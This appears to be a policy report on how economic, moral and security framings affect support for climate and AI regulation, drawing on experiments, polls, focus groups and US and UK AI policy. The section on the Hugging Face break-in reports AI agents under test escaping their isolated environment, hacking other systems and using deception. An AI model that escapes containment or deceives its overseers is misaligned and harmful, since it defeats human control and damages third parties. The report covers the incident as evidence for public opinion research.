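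### Why the factories created few defenders

The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, by the political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, found no gain for the Democrats in 2024 in counties that had received clean-energy factories. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026), which also covered elections for Congress and governor, found neither a consistent reward nor a punishment from voters. The lack of punishment was a success of sorts, because earlier studies had found that voters punish governments for major climate reforms.

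Bergquist and Shepherd interviewed people near two Ford battery plants. The one in Hardin County, Kentucky, was supposed to employ 5,000 people, or one for every 22 residents. Local leaders valued the jobs but credited them to state funding, and thought the plants would go ahead without federal help. Construction union leaders did connect the jobs to federal support. But most of the future factory workers had not yet been hired, while neighbours who disliked the projects already lived there and could vote. In Marshall, Michigan, three candidates who attacked local officials for supporting the other plant won seats on the township board. In December 2025 Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

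*Study examines why Biden failed to get credit for IRA* (Waldman, 2026) points to the same confusion over credit, reporting that voters were more likely to thank their governor than Biden for clean-energy projects. Biden more often credited his infrastructure law, which had passed with votes from both parties.

Balkir's results are more encouraging. In areas with larger credits, support for state renewable-energy requirements rose by 5 percentage points, and by 10.5 points among Republicans who did not identify strongly with their party. These results are consistent with the election studies, because someone can come to like wind farms and still vote for a Republican. Local benefits can therefore change opinion on a policy without changing how the area's member of Congress votes.

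Members sometimes do put local industry first. In 2023 the House voted on whether to impose new solar tariffs, which President Biden opposed. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* found that each solar factory in a Democrat's district more than doubled the likelihood of a vote for the tariffs. Only 12 Democrats broke with their party, and they did so on a single issue with limited consequences for the party. The 2025 repeal was part of a bill that also contained Trump's tax cuts, so a Republican who wanted to save a factory had to vote against most of the party's programme.

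Investment continued after the repeal. *Clean Investment Monitor* (Tavarez, Hess and colleagues, 2026) puts it at $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the second-highest total on record, partly because of home batteries. But manufacturing investment was 24 percent lower than a year earlier, and Environmental Defense Fund's *New investments continue as policy changes slow U.S. clean energy manufacturing* (2026) counts $39.6 billion of factory projects cancelled since the start of 2025. The repeal therefore hurt the factories meant to protect the law more than it hurt clean energy as a whole.

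### Adding jobs and housing to a climate bill

The Inflation Reduction Act also drew on the idea that climate policy is more popular as part of a larger economic package. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) tested this by asking Americans about climate proposals with and without other measures. Adding a job guarantee, retraining for fossil-fuel workers or unionised clean-energy jobs raised support by 6 to 14 percentage points, according to Climate Advocacy Lab's *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*. Democrats' support rose most, but none of the economic additions reduced Republicans' support.

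These gains are much larger than those from most climate messages, but they come from adding a separate policy rather than from framing. A job guarantee costs money and has its own supporters, so someone who backs the package may want the guarantee and be indifferent to the climate.

UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations* reports less promising results from a later experiment with 2,521 American adults. Adding economic redistribution or infrastructure spending to climate policy made no significant difference to support. Adding social justice measures, such as race and gender quotas for contracts, reduced support among conservatives and moderates, while adding a pause on environmental regulations reduced it among liberals and moderates. The researchers think people dislike the parts they oppose more strongly than they like the parts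 they support. Advocates should therefore worry more about including measures a group hates than about leaving out ones it would quite like.

### What happens when the numbers change

A policy that people support because it saves them money can lose support when prices rise, even if it did not cause the rise. Advocates who promise lower bills also give opponents a claim they can check. In 2023 Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer, an independent official, estimated that the carbon charge would leave most households worse off once it had slowed the economy. He later found that his office had included the effects of the industrial carbon price by mistake, and the corrected figures in October 2024 showed a smaller cost. By then, opponents had been quoting the original figures for more than a year. Neither estimate included the benefit of avoiding climate damage.

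Estimates of avoided damage are even easier to dispute because they depend on how much weight people today give to the future. Economists convert a future loss into today's money by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate and t is the number of years. At a rate of 2 percent, $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today. At 7 percent it is worth about $1,150. The first Trump administration used high rates, counted only damage within the United States and valued the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at between $1 and $7. In 2023 the Biden administration put it at $190. The difference between these technical-looking estimates comes largely from judgements about what we owe to foreigners and people not yet born.

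A simpler argument against subsidies is that they cost too much. According to Balkir, estimates of the ten-year cost of the American credits ranged from $391 billion to $1.2 trillion because companies could claim as much as they qualified for. The more successful the credits were, the more money Congress could save by repealing them, and in 2025 it needed savings to help pay for tax cuts.

Some harms have no market price, and economists can cause offense by assigning one. In the mid-1990s, economists contributing to a UN climate report valued a life in a rich country at $1.5 million and one in a poor country at $100,000, because they based the figures on what people could pay to reduce risks. Several governments objected. Leaving such harms out of the calculation understates the case for acting, but putting a price on them may anger the people an advocate is trying to protect.

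### Can money crowd out a sense of duty?

Paying people to do something, or charging them for not doing it, can weaken their moral reasons for doing it. Psychologists and economists call this crowding out. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. Six of the centres introduced a small fine, and late arrivals there roughly doubled. Parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra childcare. They did not go back to arriving on time when the centres dropped it.

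Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) found a similar effect in public policy. They asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, and 51 percent said yes. When the researchers added that everyone would receive a yearly payment, acceptance fell to 25 percent. The offer may have made people feel bribed, or made them think the site was more dangerous than they had supposed.

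These studies involved actual or proposed payments, not just economic arguments. An experiment by Evans and colleagues (2013) came closer to testing framing. People who read environmental reasons for sharing a car went on to recycle more than a control group. Those who read financial reasons did not, and in a second experiment neither did those who read both. Balkir also found no spillover in areas that received larger credits, where support for renewable energy rose but support for limits on carbon emissions and for stricter clean air and water rules did not. Support for these other policies did not fall, so this isn't crowding out, but it suggests that the money won support for renewable energy rather than for environmental protection in general.

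## Which messages about AI risk move the public

Most Americans already think AI should have rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 89 percent of adults supported making companies disclose their safety-test results, 89 percent wanted independent review before release, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky system. Gallup found that 97 percent thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Messages have little room to raise support this high, or the 91 percent in the Quinnipiac poll, so their effects on salience and on support for specific rules matter more.

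### Eighteen messages on six themes

The Seismic Foundation wants the public to press governments for action on AI risk. In October 2025, its staff and two colleagues from other organisations tested which warnings might get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes how they wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (here mainly the danger that AI could wipe out humanity). Over two days, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and people picked the most and the least compelling.

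Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests that the theme mattered more than the wording. Messages about weapons had a modest appeal overall and did best among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of the six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

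None of the three frames clearly moves the public most. Jobs are mainly an economic theme, but people in Seismic's focus groups also talked about respect and the fear of being replaceable, which are closer to moral concerns. Children and inequality are both moral themes, but children ranked near the top and inequality near the bottom. Extinction and weapons can both be security arguments, and people preferred the argument about weapons.

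Like the five-country climate experiment, this test had no control group and made people choose between messages, so it can rank them but can't show whether any would increase support for a policy. It also relied on people's guesses about what would make them act. The focus groups are a reason to doubt those guesses. Participants who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

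With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower the theme's average. In the mental health theme, that message was about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. People picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Better writing might similarly have raised the average for existential risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it ranks last because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers they can relate to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them in the case of AI.

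The ranking also supports their preferred strategy of mobilising people around everyday harms, then pressing for testing, audits and liability rules that would also help prevent catastrophes. They accept that such a campaign could stall at parental controls for chatbots. So a message that wins more signatures may still lead to a narrower law.

### Testing warnings against a control group

Warnings about extinction change some beliefs compared with no warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe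 by 0.28 on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, or about six or seven points on a 0–100 scale.

Messages about existential risk may also increase support for regulation. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Roniger tested fearful, hopeful and mixed articles about existential risk on 1,200 Americans. The fearful version raised people's sense of risk most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three versions increased support for regulation, but the hopeful one did so most, apparently because it also made people more confident that regulation would work.

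Republicans in Roniger's sample already saw more risk but supported regulation less, so frightening them further might not have persuaded many to support it. Roniger wrote the articles and acknowledges that they differed in more than emotion, and that some of the analysis was exploratory. Even so, these results are a good reason not to read Seismic's ranking as proof that talk of extinction fails, because people may find it less compelling than talk of jobs and still respond to it.

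An experiment about a less dramatic danger shows more clearly how much such messages change support for policy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental costs, its environmental benefits or nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text about costs made people's view of AI's environmental impact 29 points more negative. But it raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points, or less than three points on a 0–100 scale. Messages about climate change have effects of about the same size. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

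The text about benefits, which described how AI could save energy in buildings, had a larger effect on a different policy. It raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points on the same 200-point scale. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this was because the message and the subsidy were about the same thing. If so, a campaigner who wants a testing law should explain what testing would prevent instead of describing the dangers of AI in general.

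Describing a specific victim also helps a message raise concern. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about an identifiable person raised it more than those built on statistics. This may be one reason child safety does well as a theme, since news coverage had already made several teenagers' deaths familiar.

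### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some researchers object to warnings about extinction even if the warnings persuade people. They think these warnings benefit technology companies by drawing attention away from biased decisions, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes.

Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments to test whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms. In February, headlines about extinction slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms. In May, such headlines lowered ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such fall in the larger June experiment. Participants in all groups rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi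 conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right for individuals who have just read some headlines.

Legislatures differ from individuals because committee time spent on superintelligence cannot be spent on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against this kind of distraction in individuals. But it leaves open whether existential warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

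*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is more sceptical that talk of extinction distracts from current harms. Critics blame such talk for hype and investment in AI, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction. The article accepts that executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while calling for self-regulation. Distraction is also more likely if a speaker discusses only future systems in abstract terms and plays down what is happening now. Measuring how often this occurs would require counting hearings, bills or research grants rather than surveying the public again.

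### Explaining bias and power

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, has tested messages about AI's present harms. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to appeal to justice, explain how AI repeats society's biases and give concrete examples from policing, child welfare and health care. The advice draws on interviews, group discussions and three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. The experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, starting before ChatGPT's release and ending a few months after it.

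Each experiment had a control group that read no message. A message describing AI as echoing the interests of powerful people increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 percent relative to the control group. A version about bias alone increased it by 1.75 percent, which was not statistically significant. The message about powerful people also helped people see that biased AI harms particular communities.

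The FrameWorks Institute asked about policies, such as making companies check their products for bias every year, but the experimental effects it presents to support its advice concern how well people understand AI. Someone may learn that an algorithm is biased and still oppose a law against it, so these results are weak evidence that a justice argument would help pass a bill. The experiments compared fairness, rights and justice arguments, but did not test security or economic ones.

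FrameWorks also recommends telling people that AI is a computer process without human awareness. In its focus groups, this reassured participants who feared that AI might take over, and the institute considered that a success because those participants could then discuss bias. Campaigners who want rules against losing control of AI would not want that fear to be calmed.

### The Hugging Face break-in

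In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, could hack computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

The research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI risk using dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show their reaction from moment to moment. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions with conservative and liberal men and women in late July and again in August. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

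For its August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Conservatives now found catastrophic risk plausible, whereas the July groups had considered it conjecture. Several people mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

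These focus groups had no random assignment, and the break-in was not the only change to the script. The August version also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and a claim that AI is dehumanising in place of one that it makes people dumber. But the contrast is large enough to take seriously. The break-in was new evidence more than a new frame. Both scripts contained the same warning of catastrophe, but the second supported it with an example that did not depend on trusting a billionaire.

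The story may have had little effect on support for regulation because support was already high. In July, participants supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The six were federal testing, incident reporting, a "kill switch", stricter export controls on AI chips, state laws if Congress did nothing, and more local say over data centres. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them. The break-in might still make people care more about the issue, but Engagious did not report how highly participants ranked the issue before and after hearing the story.

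### Changing the policy along with the argument

Polls with larger samples don't necessarily isolate the argument any better. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways and found support ranging from 59 to 78 percent. It concluded that support persists however the question is framed. The full wording, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), shows that the policies changed along with the arguments:

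| Policy | Who checks the models | Reason or danger mentioned | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for national security risks | Government experts | Cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks | 59% |
| A formal review before release | The government | Public safety, as with other products | 65% |
| A law requiring tests before release | The companies | Large-scale harm and hostile countries | 71% |
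| Mandatory safeguards, as opposed to no regulation | Not stated | Bioweapons and AI that evades human control | 78% |

Support for a law requiring tests was 12 points higher than support for government testing. The difference could come from the reason given, but people may also prefer companies to do the testing or like the idea of a law. The institute says it used some split-sample experiments, in which different people see different wordings, but it does not identify any of these questions as part of one in its published results.

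Support for a policy also depends on the alternative. When the only other choice was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent wanted to ban new data centres from their community. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when people could choose data centres with safeguards instead. This 19-point drop is much larger than the effect of Brodeur and colleagues' message on support for regulation. The 84 percent who agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI were responding to a statement that described the risk as serious.

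The party figures fit Seismic's finding about weapons. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support national security testing (65 to 56 percent) and export controls (72 to 61 percent), while Democrats were more likely to support government-led safety standards (67 to 61 percent). But there were only about 350 respondents from each party, so most of these gaps could be due to chance. Support for a formal review before release differed by only two points between the parties.

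In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of AI policy proposals. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, relied on governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. These features were assigned randomly, so the effect of each could be measured separately. People chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other two choices. The preference for safety was weaker among people with high incomes, university education and professional jobs, a group that probably includes most legislators.

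Lundgren and Tallberg varied what a policy would do but not the reasons given for supporting it. Their results can therefore help a legislator design a popular rule, but not decide which arguments to make for it.

### Safety against beating China

Opponents of regulation often argue that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, so several pollsters have asked Americans how much they care about this. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead as a result, in an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

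*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll in which more people supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The poll may be less informative than the headline suggests, because respondents could agree with both statements rather than having to choose between them. Its sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, is a coalition of creative organisations that wants AI companies to respect copyright, so it had an interest in the result.

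Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34 percent said somewhat important and 22 percent said not too or not at all important. Fifty-four percent of Republicans said extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats, as did 56 percent of people aged 65 and over, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Pew did not ask whether people would give up any safety to stay ahead. Three times as many people thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was, so many Americans may not believe their country has a lead to lose.

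In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, majorities supported stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, but majorities also supported keeping the country's lead and slowing China down. Worry about China doesn't always count against regulation. AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports another June 2026 poll, in which two-thirds of voters thought keeping powerful AI away from hostile countries should come before faster innovation, and 21 percent disagreed.

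National security experts may be less committed to the AI race than the politicians who invoke it. In a survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most respondents thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at least as high as they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

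Cooperation with other countries divides the parties more, at least under some wordings. In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with others. When the AI Policy Institute asked a month later whether the country should work with others on shared safety standards, 49 percent of Republicans said yes and 33 percent said no. The results probably differ partly because only the Fox News poll offered acting independently as an alternative. In the Engagious groups, some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, but most of these men favoured a binding international agreement.

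*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an experiment published in 2019, randomly assigned arguments about China. Researchers told Americans that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a security official's call to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning of catastrophic war from Elon Musk, or the same warning from Stephen Hawking with an appeal to use AI for the good of all people. The messages mostly had little effect, except that the Musk article reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 percent.

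Comparing the security official's message with Hawking's is close to comparing a security argument with a moral one, but the messages differed in who was speaking as well as in the reasons given. The policies were also military spending and cooperation with China, not rules for companies.

### Which evidence deserves the most weight

An advocate choosing an argument for a bill should give the most weight to controlled experiments that measured support for a policy. An argument's popularity in a large poll is a poor substitute because it also depends on the policy and the alternatives.

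| Design, strongest first | Studies | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages, a control group and a measure of policy support | Brodeur and colleagues; Roniger, with more caution | Whether a message changes support |
| Random messages and a control group, with published results on beliefs | Hoes and Gilardi; FrameWorks Institute | Whether a message changes what people think AI does |
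| Random policy features | Lundgren and Tallberg | Which rules people prefer |
| Repeated choices of the best and worst message | Trippenbach and colleagues | Which messages seem most compelling |
| Opinion polls | AI Policy Institute; Swartz; Pew Research Center | How popular a position is under one wording |
| Focus groups | Engagious | Which ideas are worth testing properly |

These methods would rank differently for other purposes. Focus groups are the best of them for discovering why a message fails. Surveys test only the messages that researchers think to include, and nobody running one in early July would have thought to include a story about Hugging Face.

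### An experiment on one rule

None of these studies compared moral, security and economic arguments for the same AI policy. The earlier experiments on hiring algorithms compared moral arguments with practical ones but did not test a security argument.

Researchers could test these arguments on a rule requiring developers to let outside testers examine an advanced model before release. All participants would first read the same description of the rule, including who does the testing, how long it takes and what it might add to prices. If the description left out the delay and possible price increases, nearly everyone might support the rule from the start, leaving little room for one argument to raise support more than another. Researchers would then randomly assign participants to read about a company's duty to those it endangers, the threat from hostile states and criminals, or the cost of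 repairing damage later. A fourth group would read no argument.

Each argument should come in several versions, all with the same speaker and similar in length and in how alarming they are. With only one version, a clumsy text like Seismic's message about the AI therapist could make the whole argument look weak. Half of each group would also read the race argument, since voters would hear it in a real campaign.

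Besides support on a 0–100 scale, the researchers should measure how highly people rank AI among other issues and whether they would accept a weaker rule. They could also invite all participants to send a message to their representative and count how many do. A second survey a few weeks later would show whether any effects last.

The experiment would have to be large, because the effects are probably small. Suppose the standard deviation of support is 25 points and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of people they need in each group is

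n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 ÷ 3)² ≈ 1,090

The four groups would therefore need about 4,400 people in total. Finding out whether the race argument reduces a frame's effect by three points would take four times as many, or about 17,400. That is more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited, but a well-funded research group could do it.

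## Security arguments in AI policy and the race with China

Britain and the United States have cited security to justify limits on chip exports, the work of their AI institutes and a new American programme to test models before release. Opponents of regulation also appeal to security, arguing that regulation would hold their country back in the race with China.

### Two institutes with new names

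Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. The British government thought the declaration did too little about national security.

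In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to evaluate national security risks and to resist foreign regulation of American technology. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the spring of 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards for these tests.

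Neither the British nor the American AI testing institute can make a company hand over a model. Both governments set them up without a statute, so a later government could close them just as easily. Yet the British institute has worked under Conservative and Labour prime ministers, and the American one survived Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI. The security remit probably helped the American one, because the Trump administration could keep the testers and drop the word "safety", which it associated with regulation.

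### Controls on chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, arguing that they would strengthen China's military. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Exporters who ignore the controls risk heavy fines and prison. The controls were issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date.

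The Act lets the Commerce Department decide which chips need a licence, so a president can loosen the controls without asking Congress. In August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China if the company gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December he said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 percent. The controls remained after the presidency changed parties, but they became weaker, and the government began to sell exceptions to a rule it had justified as a way to prevent a Chinese military advantage.

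### Tests after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The White House drafted an order on testing such models, but in May Trump cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters, "We're leading China," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The Washington Times (2026) relayed reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks had opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it.

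Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June, with a review period of 30 days instead of 90. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Federal agencies have to carry out the order, but developers don't have to take part, and the order bars the use of its testing section to create a mandatory licence.

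Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement by another route. In a letter of 12 June, it directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic removed both models for everyone in response, according to the Harvard Law Review. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) traces the letter's authority to the 2018 Act and a regulation that lets officials tell a single company that it needs a licence. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review, S&P Global (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew the controls within weeks, after a review with the company.

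| Measure | Does it bind companies? | What a new government could do |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Close it or change its remit without a vote in Parliament |
| CAISI | No | Reorganise it within the Commerce Department |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Rewrite the list of chips; only Congress can repeal the Act |
| Executive Order 14409 and its testing framework | No | Revoke the order on its first day |
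| June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models | Yes, until withdrawn | Use the same power again |

Both binding measures rely on export law, which Congress did not write to regulate AI safety. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt, so a court might strike down a second letter like the one to Anthropic. A developer that sold only to Americans could also avoid such controls, however dangerous its model was. As with pathogen research, security arguments have produced several policies quickly, and the part backed by a statute is the most likely to last.

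### Threats and risks in 25 documents

These policies all mention security, but securitization also requires an audience to accept exceptional measures against a mortal threat. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) looks for it in 25 American "speech acts" (documents and public statements) from government bodies, scientists and technical organisations, CNN and the *New York Times*. The researchers labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together, then interpreted the passages in their political context.

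They found two ways of talking about security. Threat language names an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions, often through ordinary regulation. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, is a clear example of threat language, with 696 references to China. Biden's 2023 order is mostly risk language:

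| Share of all codes in the document | Commission report, 2019 | Biden's order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 10.7% | 1.6% |
| Regulation | 3.3% | 20.3% |

People who talked about adversaries seldom talked about regulation in the same passage. Across all 25 texts, the code "regulation" appeared alongside "risk" 66 times, "threat" 7 times and "adversary" once. "Risk" was a more common code, but that explains only part of the gap. "Regulation" accompanied about 6 percent of the appearances of "risk", 2 percent of those of "threat" and 0.4 percent of those of "adversary".

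Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute threat language to rivalry with China and to the missions of defence bodies. Risk language comes more from administrative agencies, which already have regulatory tools and turn an alarming problem into routine work. Scientists tend to describe a danger to all of humanity, a framing the researchers call macrosecuritization. The researchers had too few documents to determine whether the president's party also mattered. Most of the threat documents dated from Trump's first term, but one of his orders from that period used mainly risk language.

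They argue that threat language encourages secrecy, takes resources from other priorities and feeds competition between states, while risk language can leave people permanently anxious. They prefer risk language and hope AI will eventually become a matter of ordinary politics. But they don't think national security measures always harm other countries. For example, if the United States made its companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal.

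The study is good evidence about vocabulary but weaker evidence about consequences, which the researchers infer from theory and examples without following any policy to see what happened to it. They also treat the reporting requirement in Biden's order as something that normal politics could have produced. That may be true, but the order, though written in the language of risk, still needed a security law to bind anyone. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that gives presidents special powers over industry for national defence.

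The letter to Anthropic is the closest example in 2026 of the exceptional measures the theory describes, and it was in force for only a few weeks. The race argument fits the theory more oddly, because its supporters present a Chinese victory as a mortal threat, but the exceptional measure they want is for the government not to impose the safety rules it would normally apply to a dangerous product.

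### Four premises of the race argument

Trump's reason for cancelling the first order was a short version of the race argument. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. AI will decide which countries are powerful.
2. China will not restrain itself.
3. Rules slow down the country that adopts them.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks of doing without the rules.

If all four are true, the United States should not adopt the rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and judges it by its own standard of whether it makes a country safer.

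**AI will decide which countries are powerful.** *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's version of this premise, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A country whose AI can break into its rivals' computers or plan military operations has an immediate advantage, and it may also be able to use that AI to build a better one. The paper opposes racing but accepts that such a cycle could give one state a decisive advantage very quickly.

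Abiri replies that leads in AI do not last. On one public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Published research, open models and engineers who change jobs spread the leader's methods.

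Those figures are old for this field. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, American companies had regained some of their advantage by June 2026, with Mythos as the main example. Abiri also uses the Chinese company DeepSeek to show that clever engineering can offset a chip shortage, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Leads evidently shrink and grow, which is a problem both for Abiri and for anyone who expects to win once and stay ahead. AI that speeds up its own development might break this pattern, but rankings from 2025 can't show whether it will.

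One security argument against regulating AI is that China will not restrain itself. Sacks wrote in January 2025 that Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and answered, "Obviously not." Xi Jinping's description of AI as a strategic technology supports this view, as does Beijing's warning against any international framework that might contain China's progress.

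Sacks was wrong about regulation. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. According to Sheehan, developers must register their models and test them with thousands of questions about sensitive subjects, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be "correct". Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months. But the main purpose of these rules was censorship, and a government can control what chatbots say about politics while racing to build a superintelligence. The better reply, from Rendall and colleagues, is that China does not yet appear bent on such a race. It could still decide to race, and an American rush to build superintelligence is one of the things that might lead it to do so.

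**Rules slow down the country that adopts them.** Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The Chinese tests delayed models at first, and some companies gave up on generative AI because of the requirements. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs, with small banks hit hardest.

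However, Chinese companies largely caught up while working under heavier rules than any in America. Sheehan thinks that money, researchers and computing power matter far more than regulation. He doesn't claim that the rules helped, and China might have caught up sooner without them. Abiri goes further, arguing that good regulation speeds up innovation. One example is the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. That is evidence that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but not that having a review is faster than having none.

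How long a regulation delays the release of an AI model matters more than whether it causes any delay. If the United States leads China by six months, a 30-day review before release uses up at most a sixth of that lead, and the developer can work on its next model during the review.

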